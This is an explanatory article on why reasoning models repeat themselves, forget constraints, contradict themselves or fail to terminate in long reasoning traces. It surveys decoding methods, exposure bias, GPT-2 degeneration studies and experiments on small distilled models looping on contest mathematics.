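# How reasoning models lose coherence in very long reasoning traces

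## Reasoning traces and the ways they break down

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and on a hard problem in mathematics or programming it can run to tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was the first highly capable one whose traces outsiders could read. The extra writing has brought large gains on difficult problems, but over a long trace the model can also lose coherence. It may repeat itself, drop a condition of the task, contradict an earlier conclusion, or go on writing until the system cuts it off.

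The invented trace below contains all four faults, though real traces go wrong over far greater lengths. The task is to count the three-digit numbers that use only the digits 1 to 5, repeat no digit, begin with an odd digit and end with an even one.

> The first digit is 1, 3 or 5, so three choices. The last digit is 2 or 4, so two choices.
>
> The middle digit can be any of the five, so the count is 3 × 2 × 5 = 30.
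>
> Let me verify. The first digit is 1 or 3, so two choices, and the count is 2 × 2 × 5 = 20.
>
> Wait, let me check the middle digit. It can be any of the five. Wait, let me check the

The correct count is 18, because once the first and last digits are chosen, only three remain for the middle. The model counts all five for the middle, ignoring the ban on repeated digits. Its "verification" then counts two choices for the first digit, though it had correctly found three earlier, without noting the change. After that, it loops until it reaches the token limit and the text stops mid-sentence. The user gets no answer, a failure called non-termination.

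### How a model writes a trace

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, reckon with about 1.33 tokens to an English word, which makes a trace of 32,000 tokens a little shorter than Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. At each step the model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it to the text, and the next step begins. Given the prompt, the probability of a whole trace is therefore a product with one factor per token:

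p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, including the bad ones. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) calls this process irrevocable because the model cannot revise a token after sampling it. The model can write "wait, that is wrong" and redo the step, but the wrong step stays in the context and continues to influence later tokens.

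The model also has no separate record of its reasoning. The software stores intermediate computations for earlier tokens to save time, but these derive entirely from the same text. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) points out that this arrangement lacks an explicit record of which claims have support, which conflict and which remain open. In the invented trace, the ban on repeated digits exists only as a few words in the prompt, and the model has to apply it again when it counts the choices for the middle digit.

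Ordinary reasoning models only append to what they have written, but there are exceptions. Gat and colleagues propose a method that reopens a small window of recent tokens and samples them again. *Reviser* (2026) presents an experimental model that can delete what it has written. *Sculptor* (2025) mentions diffusion language models, which refine a whole sequence in parallel.

How the system picks each token also matters. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable one. Otherwise it draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the system draws them in those proportions at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.69 and 0.31, and temperature 0 is the same as greedy decoding. Experimenters like greedy decoding because it removes chance from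 the comparison, but language models have been known to repeat themselves endlessly under it since GPT-2.

Two limits restrict the length of a trace. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including both prompt and output. Belcak and colleagues list windows from 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.05 million for GPT 5.6 Sol. The token budget is the limit that an operator or experimenter sets on the output, and it is usually far smaller. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) allows 32,000 tokens for the reasoning and the finished program together, so longer reasoning leaves less room for code. Generation stops when the budget runs out. An experimenter can instead force the model to answer. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar,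 2026) limits the reasoning tokens and, at the limit, allows the model to produce only the special marker that closes the trace, so the model must answer from the reasoning it has done so far.

Reasoning models write long traces largely because of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of trace that earned a reward more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a preliminary version of its R1 model, with rewards for the accuracy and format of its output. R1-Zero began going back over its earlier text, with openings such as "wait" or "alternatively", without being explicitly taught to. These rewards don't grade individual steps, so a trace with a muddled middle can still earn the full reward for accuracy if the final answer is right.

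Smaller models often acquire the ability through distillation instead, in which developers train a smaller student model to reproduce traces written by a strong teacher model. During this training the student always continues the teacher's text, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

### Detecting the four breakdowns

Verbatim loops are the easiest fault to find by program. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a trace as looping if some run of 30 tokens occurs in it at least 20 times. Twist and colleagues work backwards from the end. Their program takes the last 64 characters of the trace, finds the nearest earlier place where the same characters occur, treats the distance between them as one cycle, and follows the pattern back to the point where it breaks. It reports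 a loop only if the repeating stretch covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. These rules can disagree. If a model repeats a long sentence twenty times, breaks free and finishes normally, Pipis and colleagues count a loop and Twist and colleagues do not, because their method looks for repetition that is still running when the trace ends. (Both would pass the invented trace, which is much too short.)

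False alarms are a real worry, since honest derivations repeat themselves as well. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) notes that some repetition is unavoidable as a text grows, because the vocabulary stays the same size. The monitor in *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) guards against this. Once the model has used a quarter of its budget, the monitor examines the last 256 tokens and computes a repetition rate

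repₙ = Σ max(0, count(g) − 1) / Nₙ

where g stands for each distinct run of n tokens, count(g) for the number of times it occurs, and Nₙ for the total number of runs. A run that occurs five times adds four to the sum. The monitor uses runs of 16 and 32 tokens, and it also checks whether the latest text brings in any new mathematical information before it treats the repetition as a fault.

Semantic loops, in which the model repeats an idea in new words, are harder to detect. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures how many short word sequences different windows of the trace share, but this works only to the extent that the new wording reuses the old. When it doesn't, a person or another model has to read the trace.

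To detect lost constraints and lost intermediate results, researchers have to check the state, meaning the values or positions that the model carries from one step to the next. They therefore favour puzzles in which a program can work out the true state. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) use grid puzzles and a program that tests each proposed solution against the rules. They also have a language model read the traces and label the errors, including "constraint forgetting", a move that breaks a rule of the puzzle. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measures how early in the trace the state begins to drift. The position of the first error matters because the steps after it may be correct arithmetic on a wrong value, and a grader who looks only at the final answer cannot distinguish them from faulty steps.

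A model may break a rule because it could never follow it, rather than because it forgot it. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) therefore counts a formatting instruction as forgotten only if the model obeyed it in the baseline run and then broke it while completing another task correctly.

Contradictions are hard to separate from corrections. *AbductionBench* (2026) gives a judging model the numbered steps of a trace and has it mark a step only if a later step conflicts with it and the reasoning never acknowledges or resolves the conflict. Explicit corrections count as backtracking instead, and refinements are not marked either. Lee and colleagues search for phrases such as "which is impossible" and "can't be right", which takes much less compute. This finds contradictions that the model points out, but it would miss the unacknowledged ones, which are arguably more dangerous, such as the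 one in the invented trace, where three choices become two without comment.

Another method is to compare the successive answers in a trace. Lee and colleagues collect the answers that a model commits to as it reasons, which in the invented trace would be 30 and then 20. Many traces contain no such statements, so Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, force the model to answer. They cut the trace after each sentence, insert the marker that closes the reasoning, and record the model's answer. This gives a sequence of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. Some changes are flickers, which Datta and colleagues define as a departure of at most three steps followed by a return to the old answer. To filter these out, they accept a new answer only when it has held for several steps in a row. Forced answers show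 what the model would have said if stopped, which may not match the reasoning in the trace. A change of answer is also not necessarily a fault, and one needs the correct solution to tell whether the model fixed a mistake or abandoned a right answer, which is a form of overthinking.

Twist and colleagues classify a run as non-terminating when its output reaches the token budget, all of it is reasoning, and the answer has length zero. This definition depends on the budget, so some traces that fail at 32,000 tokens might have finished at 40,000. It also doesn't specify the cause. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) separates runs that end in a tight loop, runs that end in a looser one, and runs in which the model was still correcting itself, without any verbatim loop, when the budget ran out. A longer budget could allow a model that is still correcting itself to finish,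 but it is unlikely to help much with a tight loop.

Experiments also score unfinished traces differently. Twist and colleagues do not try to recover code from them, while Oladri and colleagues search the output for an answer and can mark an unfinished trace as correct. Comparing failure rates across experiments requires checking these scoring rules first.

### Long documents and long traces

The term "long context" covers two abilities that need not go together, processing long input and generating long output. Belcak and colleagues distinguish the input context, everything the model receives in a given call, from the output context, everything it generates in that call. A typical test of long input is the "needle in a haystack", in which the experimenter hides a sentence in a long body of unrelated essays and asks the model for the fact it contains. *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research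 from Input to Output* (2025) also treats producing long, coherent text as a separate goal from processing long input.

A long reasoning trace differs from a long document in where the text comes from. A document is fixed before the model starts, so misreading page 40 does not change page 41. The model writes the trace itself, so a wrong value at token 500 becomes part of the input for every later token. Its presence there can make further errors more likely, an effect called self-conditioning. A model that finds every fact planted in a million-token document may therefore still fail to keep a running total through a few thousand tokens of its own arithmetic.

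The separation is imperfect. When a model loses track of a condition from the start of its prompt, it has partly failed to retrieve information from a long text. Agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, mix the two kinds of text thoroughly, because the input to each new call includes both their earlier output and the results of their actions.

### Why length need not do harm

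Some problems take many steps, and a model that cannot delete what it has written has to use more tokens to correct itself. Suppose the invented trace, after arriving at 30, had continued, "Wait, no digit may repeat, so only three are left for the middle, and the count is 3 × 2 × 3 = 18." The trace would be longer, but its answer would be right. Marjanović and colleagues describe this ability to backtrack, check a result and try another approach as the main difference between reasoning models and earlier language models, which tended to follow a single line of reasoning to its end.

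In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify traces by what the additional text contributes. In "effective reflection", the model makes a limited number of corrections that advance the solution, then reaches a definite answer. In "excessive reflection", it stops making useful progress and returns to much the same issues, adding little new. In "persistent looping", it repeats identical content until its token budget runs out. Length alone doesn't determine the category, so a 2,000-token trace can be excessive while a 20,000-token trace may be healthy.

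A plot of accuracy against trace length can't show on its own that length causes errors, because hard problems produce both longer traces and more wrong answers. Lee and colleagues reduce the effect of difficulty by measuring how far a trace exceeds the average length of other attempts at the same question. Even then, an early mistake can cause both the wrong answer and the unusual length, as the model repeatedly tries to fix it.

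## GPT-2's endless repetition and the first explanations

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, only continued the text it received. It wrote no reasoning trace, and OpenAI had not trained it to follow instructions. Its best-known sample, produced by random sampling, was a news article about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 the opening of that article but used a search for highly probable text instead of random sampling. The continuation began with a sentence about a study in a scientific journal, then repeated the name of the researchers' university in Mexico again and again, separated by slashes.

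Holtzman and colleagues called this neural text degeneration, a term that covers bland and incoherent text as well as loops. They used beam search, which keeps several unfinished texts at once, extends each by a token, and retains the most probable results. Greedy decoding is beam search that keeps only one text.

To measure the problem, the researchers used the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to generate 5,000 passages, each continuing the opening of a web page for at most 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended in a phrase of two or more tokens that occurred at least three times in a row. They also computed each text's perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts it. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

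| Text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 texts at once | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Sampling from all tokens, temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Nearly three quarters of the passages generated with greedy decoding ended in a loop. Beam search had a lower rate, but this makes it look somewhat better than it is, because wider beams also tend to produce shorter texts.

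Greedy text's perplexity of 1.50 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.67 per token, while the perplexity of human text corresponds to about 0.08. People regularly choose words to which the model assigns fairly low probability. The human continuation is less probable than the loop, so a failure of beam search to find good text can't explain the repetition, and a better search for probable text would move further from human writing. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this gap is intrinsic to language because people avoid stating the obvious. They therefore doubted that larger models with the same training objective would solve the problem.

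They also found a feedback loop in which the probability of a phrase rose each time they repeated it in the context. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random strings of tokens.

Sampling from the whole vocabulary avoids loops, but tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability, and together they are drawn often enough to derail the text. One such passage, about stranded whales, includes a made-up species called the "umidauda". Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed as a remedy, excludes these unlikely tokens. At each step it keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from the set. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, and p is 0.9. The first three tokens stay, with new probabilities of about 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. With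 the same p, a token with a probability of 0.95 would be the only one kept. Top-k sampling, the main alternative, always keeps the same number of tokens, however concentrated the probabilities are.

Nucleus sampling scored 0.97 on a measure that combines human ratings with the model's own probabilities, compared with 0.67 for sampling from the full vocabulary. Top-k sampling with 640 tokens scored 0.94, so nucleus sampling had only a small advantage over a well-chosen k. Nucleus sampling also leaves the model unchanged, and the repetition loops return when p is low because it then behaves much like greedy decoding.

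### Why a loop keeps going

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the feedback more closely. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, fed it a sentence repeated up to 100 times, and recorded how the probability of each token changed. With "I love oranges", for instance, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after the first "I love" with its probability after the second. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 made of random tokens.

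When a sentence appeared for the second time, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions until they levelled off. They rose faster and higher for sentences that were initially probable. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which makes it prone to repetition. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a shortcut: when the last few words match an earlier passage, it copies what came next.

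A hypothetical example shows how random sampling helps a model escape a loop. Suppose each token of a repeated 20-token sentence has reached a probability of 0.99. Sampling at temperature 1 then reproduces the whole sentence with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the text leaves the loop after four or five more rounds on average. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it would never leave the loop, even if each repeated token had a probability of only 0.51.

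It is odd that a model should learn this from human text, in which sentences almost never repeat back to back. (Xu and colleagues put the rate at 0.02% in their Wikipedia data.) Shorter repetitions are common, though. An article about a general has to name him many times, and a model that copies the name from earlier in the article will usually be right. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that models learn to loop from such ordinary repetition. Their measure, rep-2, is the share of two-word sequences in a text that duplicate another one:

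rep-2 = 1 − (distinct two-word sequences) / (all two-word sequences)

"The cat and the cat" contains four two-word sequences, of which three are distinct, so its rep-2 is 0.25. Li and colleagues sorted the text in each of five collections by rep-2, divided each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Within every collection, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

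Lists and legal formulas repeat more than stories do, so sorting text by repetition also sorts it by kind, which could explain this correlation. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on complete, unsorted collections. A model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and during training they randomly blocked attention to repeated word sequences. They report that repetition in the output fell substantially. This is better evidence because the training text stayed the same and only the model's opportunity to learn from its repetitions changed.

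Several remedies change the training objective. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) sought a model that would work with both sampling and beam search, which translation systems generally use. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token. Unlikelihood training also penalizes unwanted tokens, such as those that have already appeared in the context. The penalty for an unwanted token with probability p is −log(1 − p). This is about 0.1 when p is 0.1 and about 2.3 when p is 0.9, so it mainly affects repeated tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

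Xu and colleagues object that penalizing every repeated token also penalizes necessary repetition. The objection seems even stronger for mathematical reasoning, where a trace has to keep using the same symbols. Their method, DITTO, penalizes only repeated whole sentences. They build training texts by repeating a sentence many times, and train the model to give each token a fixed fraction of the probability it had in the previous repetition. With a fraction of one half, a probability of 0.8 would fall to 0.4 and then 0.2. They report less repetition with no loss in the model's ability to predict normal text.

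### Whether early mistakes start the loop

Self-reinforcement explains how a loop persists better than how it starts. In *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, Chiang and Chen (2021) found mistakes in the text that GPT-2 wrote just before its loops. Human readers could often tell this text from real writing. Chiang and Chen conclude that exposure bias probably causes part of the degeneration. On this account, an early mistake puts the model in a context unlike anything in its training data, where it makes further mistakes, which self-reinforcement then amplifies.

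Standard training does not teach a model how to continue after an error. Bengio and colleagues raised this general concern in 2015, before GPT-2, and Ranzato and colleagues raised it shortly afterwards. A driving program trained only on recordings of good drivers has a similar problem, because the recordings never show a car halfway off the road.

Research on imitation learning, in which programs learn from an expert's demonstrations, supplies a bound on how bad this can get. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, apply it to language models. Let T be the number of tokens and ε the average error per token when everything before it is correct. Then

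Tε ≤ total cost ≤ T²ε

Here ε can be read as the chance that a token is wrong, and the cost as the expected number of wrong tokens. At the lower end, an error has no effect on later tokens, so the expected number of wrong tokens in a trace of T tokens is Tε. At the upper end, one error makes every later token wrong. The chance of at least one error is at most Tε, and at most T tokens can be wrong, so the expected number is at most T²ε.

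With an error rate of one in a million (ε = 0.000001) and a trace of T = 10,000 tokens, the average number of wrong tokens per trace ranges from 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 to 10,000² × 0.000001 = 100. The average can reach 100 even though about 99% of traces contain no error, because in the worst case the other 1% are wrong in all 10,000 tokens.

A real model could fall anywhere between 0.01 and 100, depending on how quickly it recovers from errors. If it returned to normal within 20 tokens of each error, the total damage would be about 0.2, close to the lower end. The bound also counts all tokens equally, although in a calculation one wrong digit can matter more than a hundred clumsy words. In the worst case, the total damage grows with the square of the trace's length, but the chance that the trace contains any error still grows at most in proportion to its length.

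Arora and colleagues tried to measure how error accumulates in a small GPT-2. They had it continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens, and used a second GPT-2, trained further on Wikipedia, as a stand-in for a perfect language model. The accumulated error grew nearly quadratically with length. It exceeded its lower bound by about 61% under greedy decoding, 70% under beam search, 39% under sampling at temperature 1, and 25% at temperature 1.2.

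These results support exposure bias, but the measured error is far below the worst case. At 500 tokens, the upper bound is 500 times the minimum accumulated error, while greedy decoding produced about 1.6 times the minimum. Arora and colleagues take the difference between decoding methods as evidence that accumulated error causes repetitive text, but the causation could also run the other way. A loop is itself an unusual context, so repetition that began for some other reason could increase the measured error.

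He, Zhang and colleagues designed a more direct test in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), published in 2021 as *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. If a model's own text makes its later output worse, the model should write better after human text, and the advantage should grow with the length of the passage. They gave a model a 20-token prompt followed by a passage of 20 to 60 tokens, written either by a person or by the model, and scored the next 20 tokens. Human passages improved the automatic scores by about 1% at most. The advantage didn't grow with length, and passages of 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results.

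Human raters agreed, scoring continuations of human text about 1% higher for quality and 3% higher for consistency with what came before than continuations of the model's own text, again with no strong upward trend. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the human passage, the quality score dropped by 6% to 10%, but the harm faded as the model wrote on. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it offsets the effect of the model's own mistakes.

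By contrast, *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) reports that human ratings of a conventionally trained model fell markedly for longer outputs, while ratings of a model trained by a different method did not. When the conventional model received correct text as its context, its accuracy hardly varied with length, so the paper attributes the decline to exposure bias.

Part of the disagreement comes from the experimental set-ups. He et al. sampled from the full distribution and looked at 100 tokens of context at most. Arora et al. found the largest excess under greedy decoding and beam search, over several times that length. Quite possibly, a model recovers from its mistakes when random sampling varies its output, and gets stuck when it always takes the top token.

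A more serious limitation for reasoning traces is that He and colleagues count a continuation as recovered once it is fluent and sensible again, even if it has given a general a different career. But a calculation that continues fluently from a wrong subtotal has not recovered. Self-recovery in their sense is therefore compatible with self-conditioning.

### When the decoding rule shuts out the ending

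A model ends its text by producing a special end token. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proved that a decoding rule can make a text endless even though the model always gives that token a positive probability. The argument has four steps.

1. The model gives every token in the vocabulary, including the end token, a probability above zero. If its internal values stay within fixed limits, as they do in common designs, the end token's probability never falls below some minimum ξ.
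2. If the system samples from all tokens, the chance that the text is still running after t steps is at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ. This shrinks towards zero, so the text ends sooner or later.
3. Greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling all discard some tokens at each step. A positive probability doesn't protect the end token from being among them.
4. If the end token falls below the cut-off at every step, the system never picks it. The text is then certain to run forever, although the model itself gives endless texts a total probability of zero.

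If a model's only tokens are A, B and an end token, with fixed probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, then sampling from all three leaves less than a 1% chance that the text is still running after 100 steps. Top-k sampling with k = 2 never ends the text, because it keeps only A and B. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 never ends it either, because A and B together already reach 0.95 and the end token is excluded.

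The proof shows only that such models exist, so Welleck and colleagues also tested trained ones. They used two kinds of recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They counted an output as failing to stop if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text. Under greedy decoding, this happened in about 12% of cases with the simpler network and about 1.5% with the more advanced one. It never happened with either network when they sampled from all tokens. GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia, reached a lower limit of 500 tokens in 37.9% of cases under greedy decoding.

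Self-reinforcement fits this argument well. As a loop continues, the next repeated token comes to take up nearly all the probability, and the end token drops out of the candidate set. The marker that closes a reasoning trace could drop out in the same way, which is one possible reason a trace never ends.

Welleck and colleagues offer two fixes for non-termination. One adds the end token to the candidates at every step, whatever its rank. The other changes the model so that the end token's probability can only rise as the text grows, which eventually makes it the top choice. The second fix eliminated non-termination in GPT-2 but raised perplexity on real text from 20.9 to 27.3.

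Neither repair improves the text that comes before the ending. One network with the second repair produced a sentence in which the poet Du Fu "was a member of the Order of the Order of the Order", and the repetition continued for some time before the text ended with "the British Empire". Guaranteeing that a reasoning model stops would save tokens, but it would not improve the reasoning that its answer depends on.

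### Positions beyond the trained length

Very long texts pose a separate problem called length extrapolation, which is working correctly on sequences longer than those in training. Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most later language models, need explicit information about the order of tokens. GPT-2 learned a separate set of numbers for each of 1,024 positions and had none for later positions.

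Many later models use rotary encodings, which rotate the numbers representing a token by angles proportional to its position, so that comparisons between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Different components rotate at different speeds. The slowest may not complete a full turn within the trained length, so greater distances produce angles that did not occur in training, and the model's attention can become unreliable.

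Rescaling keeps the angles within the range used in training. To extend a model trained on 4,000 positions to 16,000, developers can divide every position by four, so token 16,000 gets the angle that token 4,000 used to have. This puts neighbouring tokens closer together, and some further training on long texts usually helps the model adjust. More refined versions rescale the slow components and leave the fast ones mostly unchanged.

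ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", replaces rotation with a penalty subtracted from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. This rule applies at any distance, but it gives distant text less weight. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, a token 1,000 places back loses 10 points, which divides its weight by about 22,000. The penalty varies between parts of the network, so some parts use more distant text than others. Even so, a model with ALiBi can stay fluent over very long text while making little use of the problem statement at the start.

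Token positions unseen in training can't explain GPT-2's loops. The passages in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment had at most 40 tokens of context and 200 of continuation, well within the 1,024 positions it was trained on.

A reasoning model may have trained on many documents longer than 30,000 tokens but never on a reasoning trace that long. Rescaling addresses the unfamiliar positions, but it doesn't train the model to reason for 30,000 tokens. A trace that fails late is therefore weak evidence of a positional fault. A proper test would place the same stretch of reasoning early and late in the context and check whether the model continues it worse in the late position.

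### How loops faded and came back

By 2023, endless repetition looked like a problem of the past. Li and colleagues examined two reasons for this, model size and instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and suitable replies. In OPT, a family of models from Meta, repetition under greedy decoding fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters. Further increases helped less, and the 66-billion-parameter version still repeated itself heavily. This partly supported Holtzman and colleagues' doubts about scale.

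Instruction tuning had a large effect that depended on the data. Before tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 had a rep-2 of 47.8%. Tuning it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies with little repetition, reduced this to 15.1%. When Li and colleagues used instruction data they had built from Wikipedia, with nearly twice Alpaca's rate of repetition, rep-2 was 54.1%, higher than before tuning. A mixture of the two sets gave 41.6%. Training on instructions evidently isn't enough by itself to reduce repetition, and Alpaca's low repetition is the more likely cause of the improvement.

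Looping returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues found little looping in several instruction-tuned models, but all the open reasoning models they tested looped at low temperature. Most providers of such models now recommend a temperature high enough to avoid it. Pipis and colleagues point out that reasoning traces are full of backtracking and reflection, in which the model returns to earlier steps. If Li and colleagues are right about training data, such traces are a natural source of loops. Developers also want small models to make up for their size by reasoning at length, so they can't rely on scale to remove the problem. Pipis and colleagues attribute the new loops largely to errors in learning, which are differences between the patterns in the training text and what the model learns from it.

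## Why small reasoning models loop on contest mathematics

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. For all 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, they collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a budget of 30,000 tokens. The table shows how often the models looped under greedy decoding, by the usual rule (30 tokens, 20 occurrences) and by a stricter one (60 occurrences). The number in most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

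| Model | Learned from traces by | Looping, 20 occurrences | Looping, 60 occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 41% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% | 3% |
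| Phi-4-reasoning | o3-mini | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini, then reinforcement learning | 45% | 42% |

Larger models loop less than smaller ones in the same family, but size doesn't predict looping well across families. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models differ by 46 percentage points in how often they loop, and OpenThinker3-7B loops far less than a Qwen distillation more than four times its size, so the training text must also matter a good deal. The pattern within families also held on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. All nine models are open, but *Circular Reasoning* (2026) also reports loops in closed commercial models.

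The rule for counting loops has to be strict. When Pipis and colleagues required only 10 tokens repeated 10 times, QwQ-32B's measured looping rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read the additional cases and found that nearly all were harmless, such as a derivation that kept using the same long algebraic expression.

The main evidence about causes comes from comparing OpenThinker3-1.5B with its teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that copied QwQ-32B's probabilities exactly would loop as often as QwQ-32B does, in 4% of responses. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops in 30%, so most of its loops must come from errors in learning. These errors can be small. If the teacher gives two continuations probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the student reverses them, the two models will choose different continuations every time under greedy decoding.

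Models also looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems in each 15-problem exam by a model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared the five hardest with the five easiest under greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hard problems and 13% of responses to the easy ones. Response length could explain some of this gap, since models write more on hard problems and so have more chances to start looping.

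The two Phi-4 models, by contrast, looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, started to present it, and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until the budget ran out. A model reaches the stage of presenting an answer more often when the problem is easy. This failure to stop probably needs a different explanation from a failure to find the next step.

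### Two looping traces

Pipis and colleagues examined two greedy traces by OpenThinker3-1.5B in detail. In the first problem, someone pairs the letters A to L at random, writes each pair in alphabetical order as a two-letter "word", and lists the six words alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G.

The model correctly calculates the number of possible pairings. The useful next step would be to notice that no two of the letters H to L can be paired with each other, because their word would come after any word containing G. Instead, the model keeps repeating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. It breaks off, restates the goal several times, and turns to the pairs that contain G, but then returns to the point about alphabetical order and repeats it until the end.

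To test whether the position was difficult, the researchers cut the trace just before the final loop and had the teacher, QwQ-32B, continue it five times, because even greedy decoding can vary slightly between runs. The teacher never looped, and its runs produced two distinct traces, one with the correct answer and one that missed a case. The student looped in all five of its own new attempts.

They then sampled 50 continuations from each model and asked GPT-5 whether each contained at least one useful insight from a prepared list. At temperature 0.7, 34 of the teacher's continuations did, compared with 1 of the student's. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 and 8. The higher temperature helped the student, but most of its continuations still contained none of the insights.

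The second problem asks how many eight-digit numbers use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model shows correctly that the four digits in odd positions must add up to 18, as must the four in even positions. It then sets aside the last digit, E, which is in an even position. The other three even-position digits should add up to 18 − E, but the model still uses 18. The seven remaining digits would then total 36, which is the sum of all eight, so E would have to be 0. The model identifies the contradiction, starts again from the divisibility rule, and makes the same mistake. It repeats this cycle about five more times.

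A new mistake gets the model out of the loop. It starts to treat each value of E separately, and for E = 2 it looks for three of the remaining digits that add up to 17 and finds all three possibilities (8 + 6 + 3, 8 + 5 + 4 and 7 + 6 + 4). It then only has to count them and move on to E = 4, but it repeats a line about 7 + 6 + 4 and 7 + 5 + 5 until the budget runs out.

When QwQ-32B continued the student's trace from the first contradiction, it found the error and reached the right answer in all five greedy runs. When it continued from the start of the final loop, by which point the text had been repeating itself for some time, it got stuck in all five, just as the student did. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports a larger test of the same kind, in which the teacher continued student traces cut off 200 tokens after repetition had begun. Under greedy decoding, it kept the loop going in 93% of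 cases. A stronger model can apparently avoid a loop if it takes over early enough, but it is much less reliable at escaping one that has already started. This is a problem for training methods in which a teacher grades or corrects the student's own text, because the teacher may rate the repetition favorably.

### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues call the pattern in the first trace "risk aversion", meaning that the model gives too much probability to safe, repetitive steps. They explain it with a small piece of mathematics.

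Suppose the training traces contain n kinds of situation, all equally common. In situation i, the teacher takes the correct step aᵢ with probability 1 − p and an easy repetitive step a₀, such as restating a known fact, with probability p. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it must use the same probabilities q₀, q₁, …, qₙ in all of them. Standard training minimises the average loss

−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) · (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

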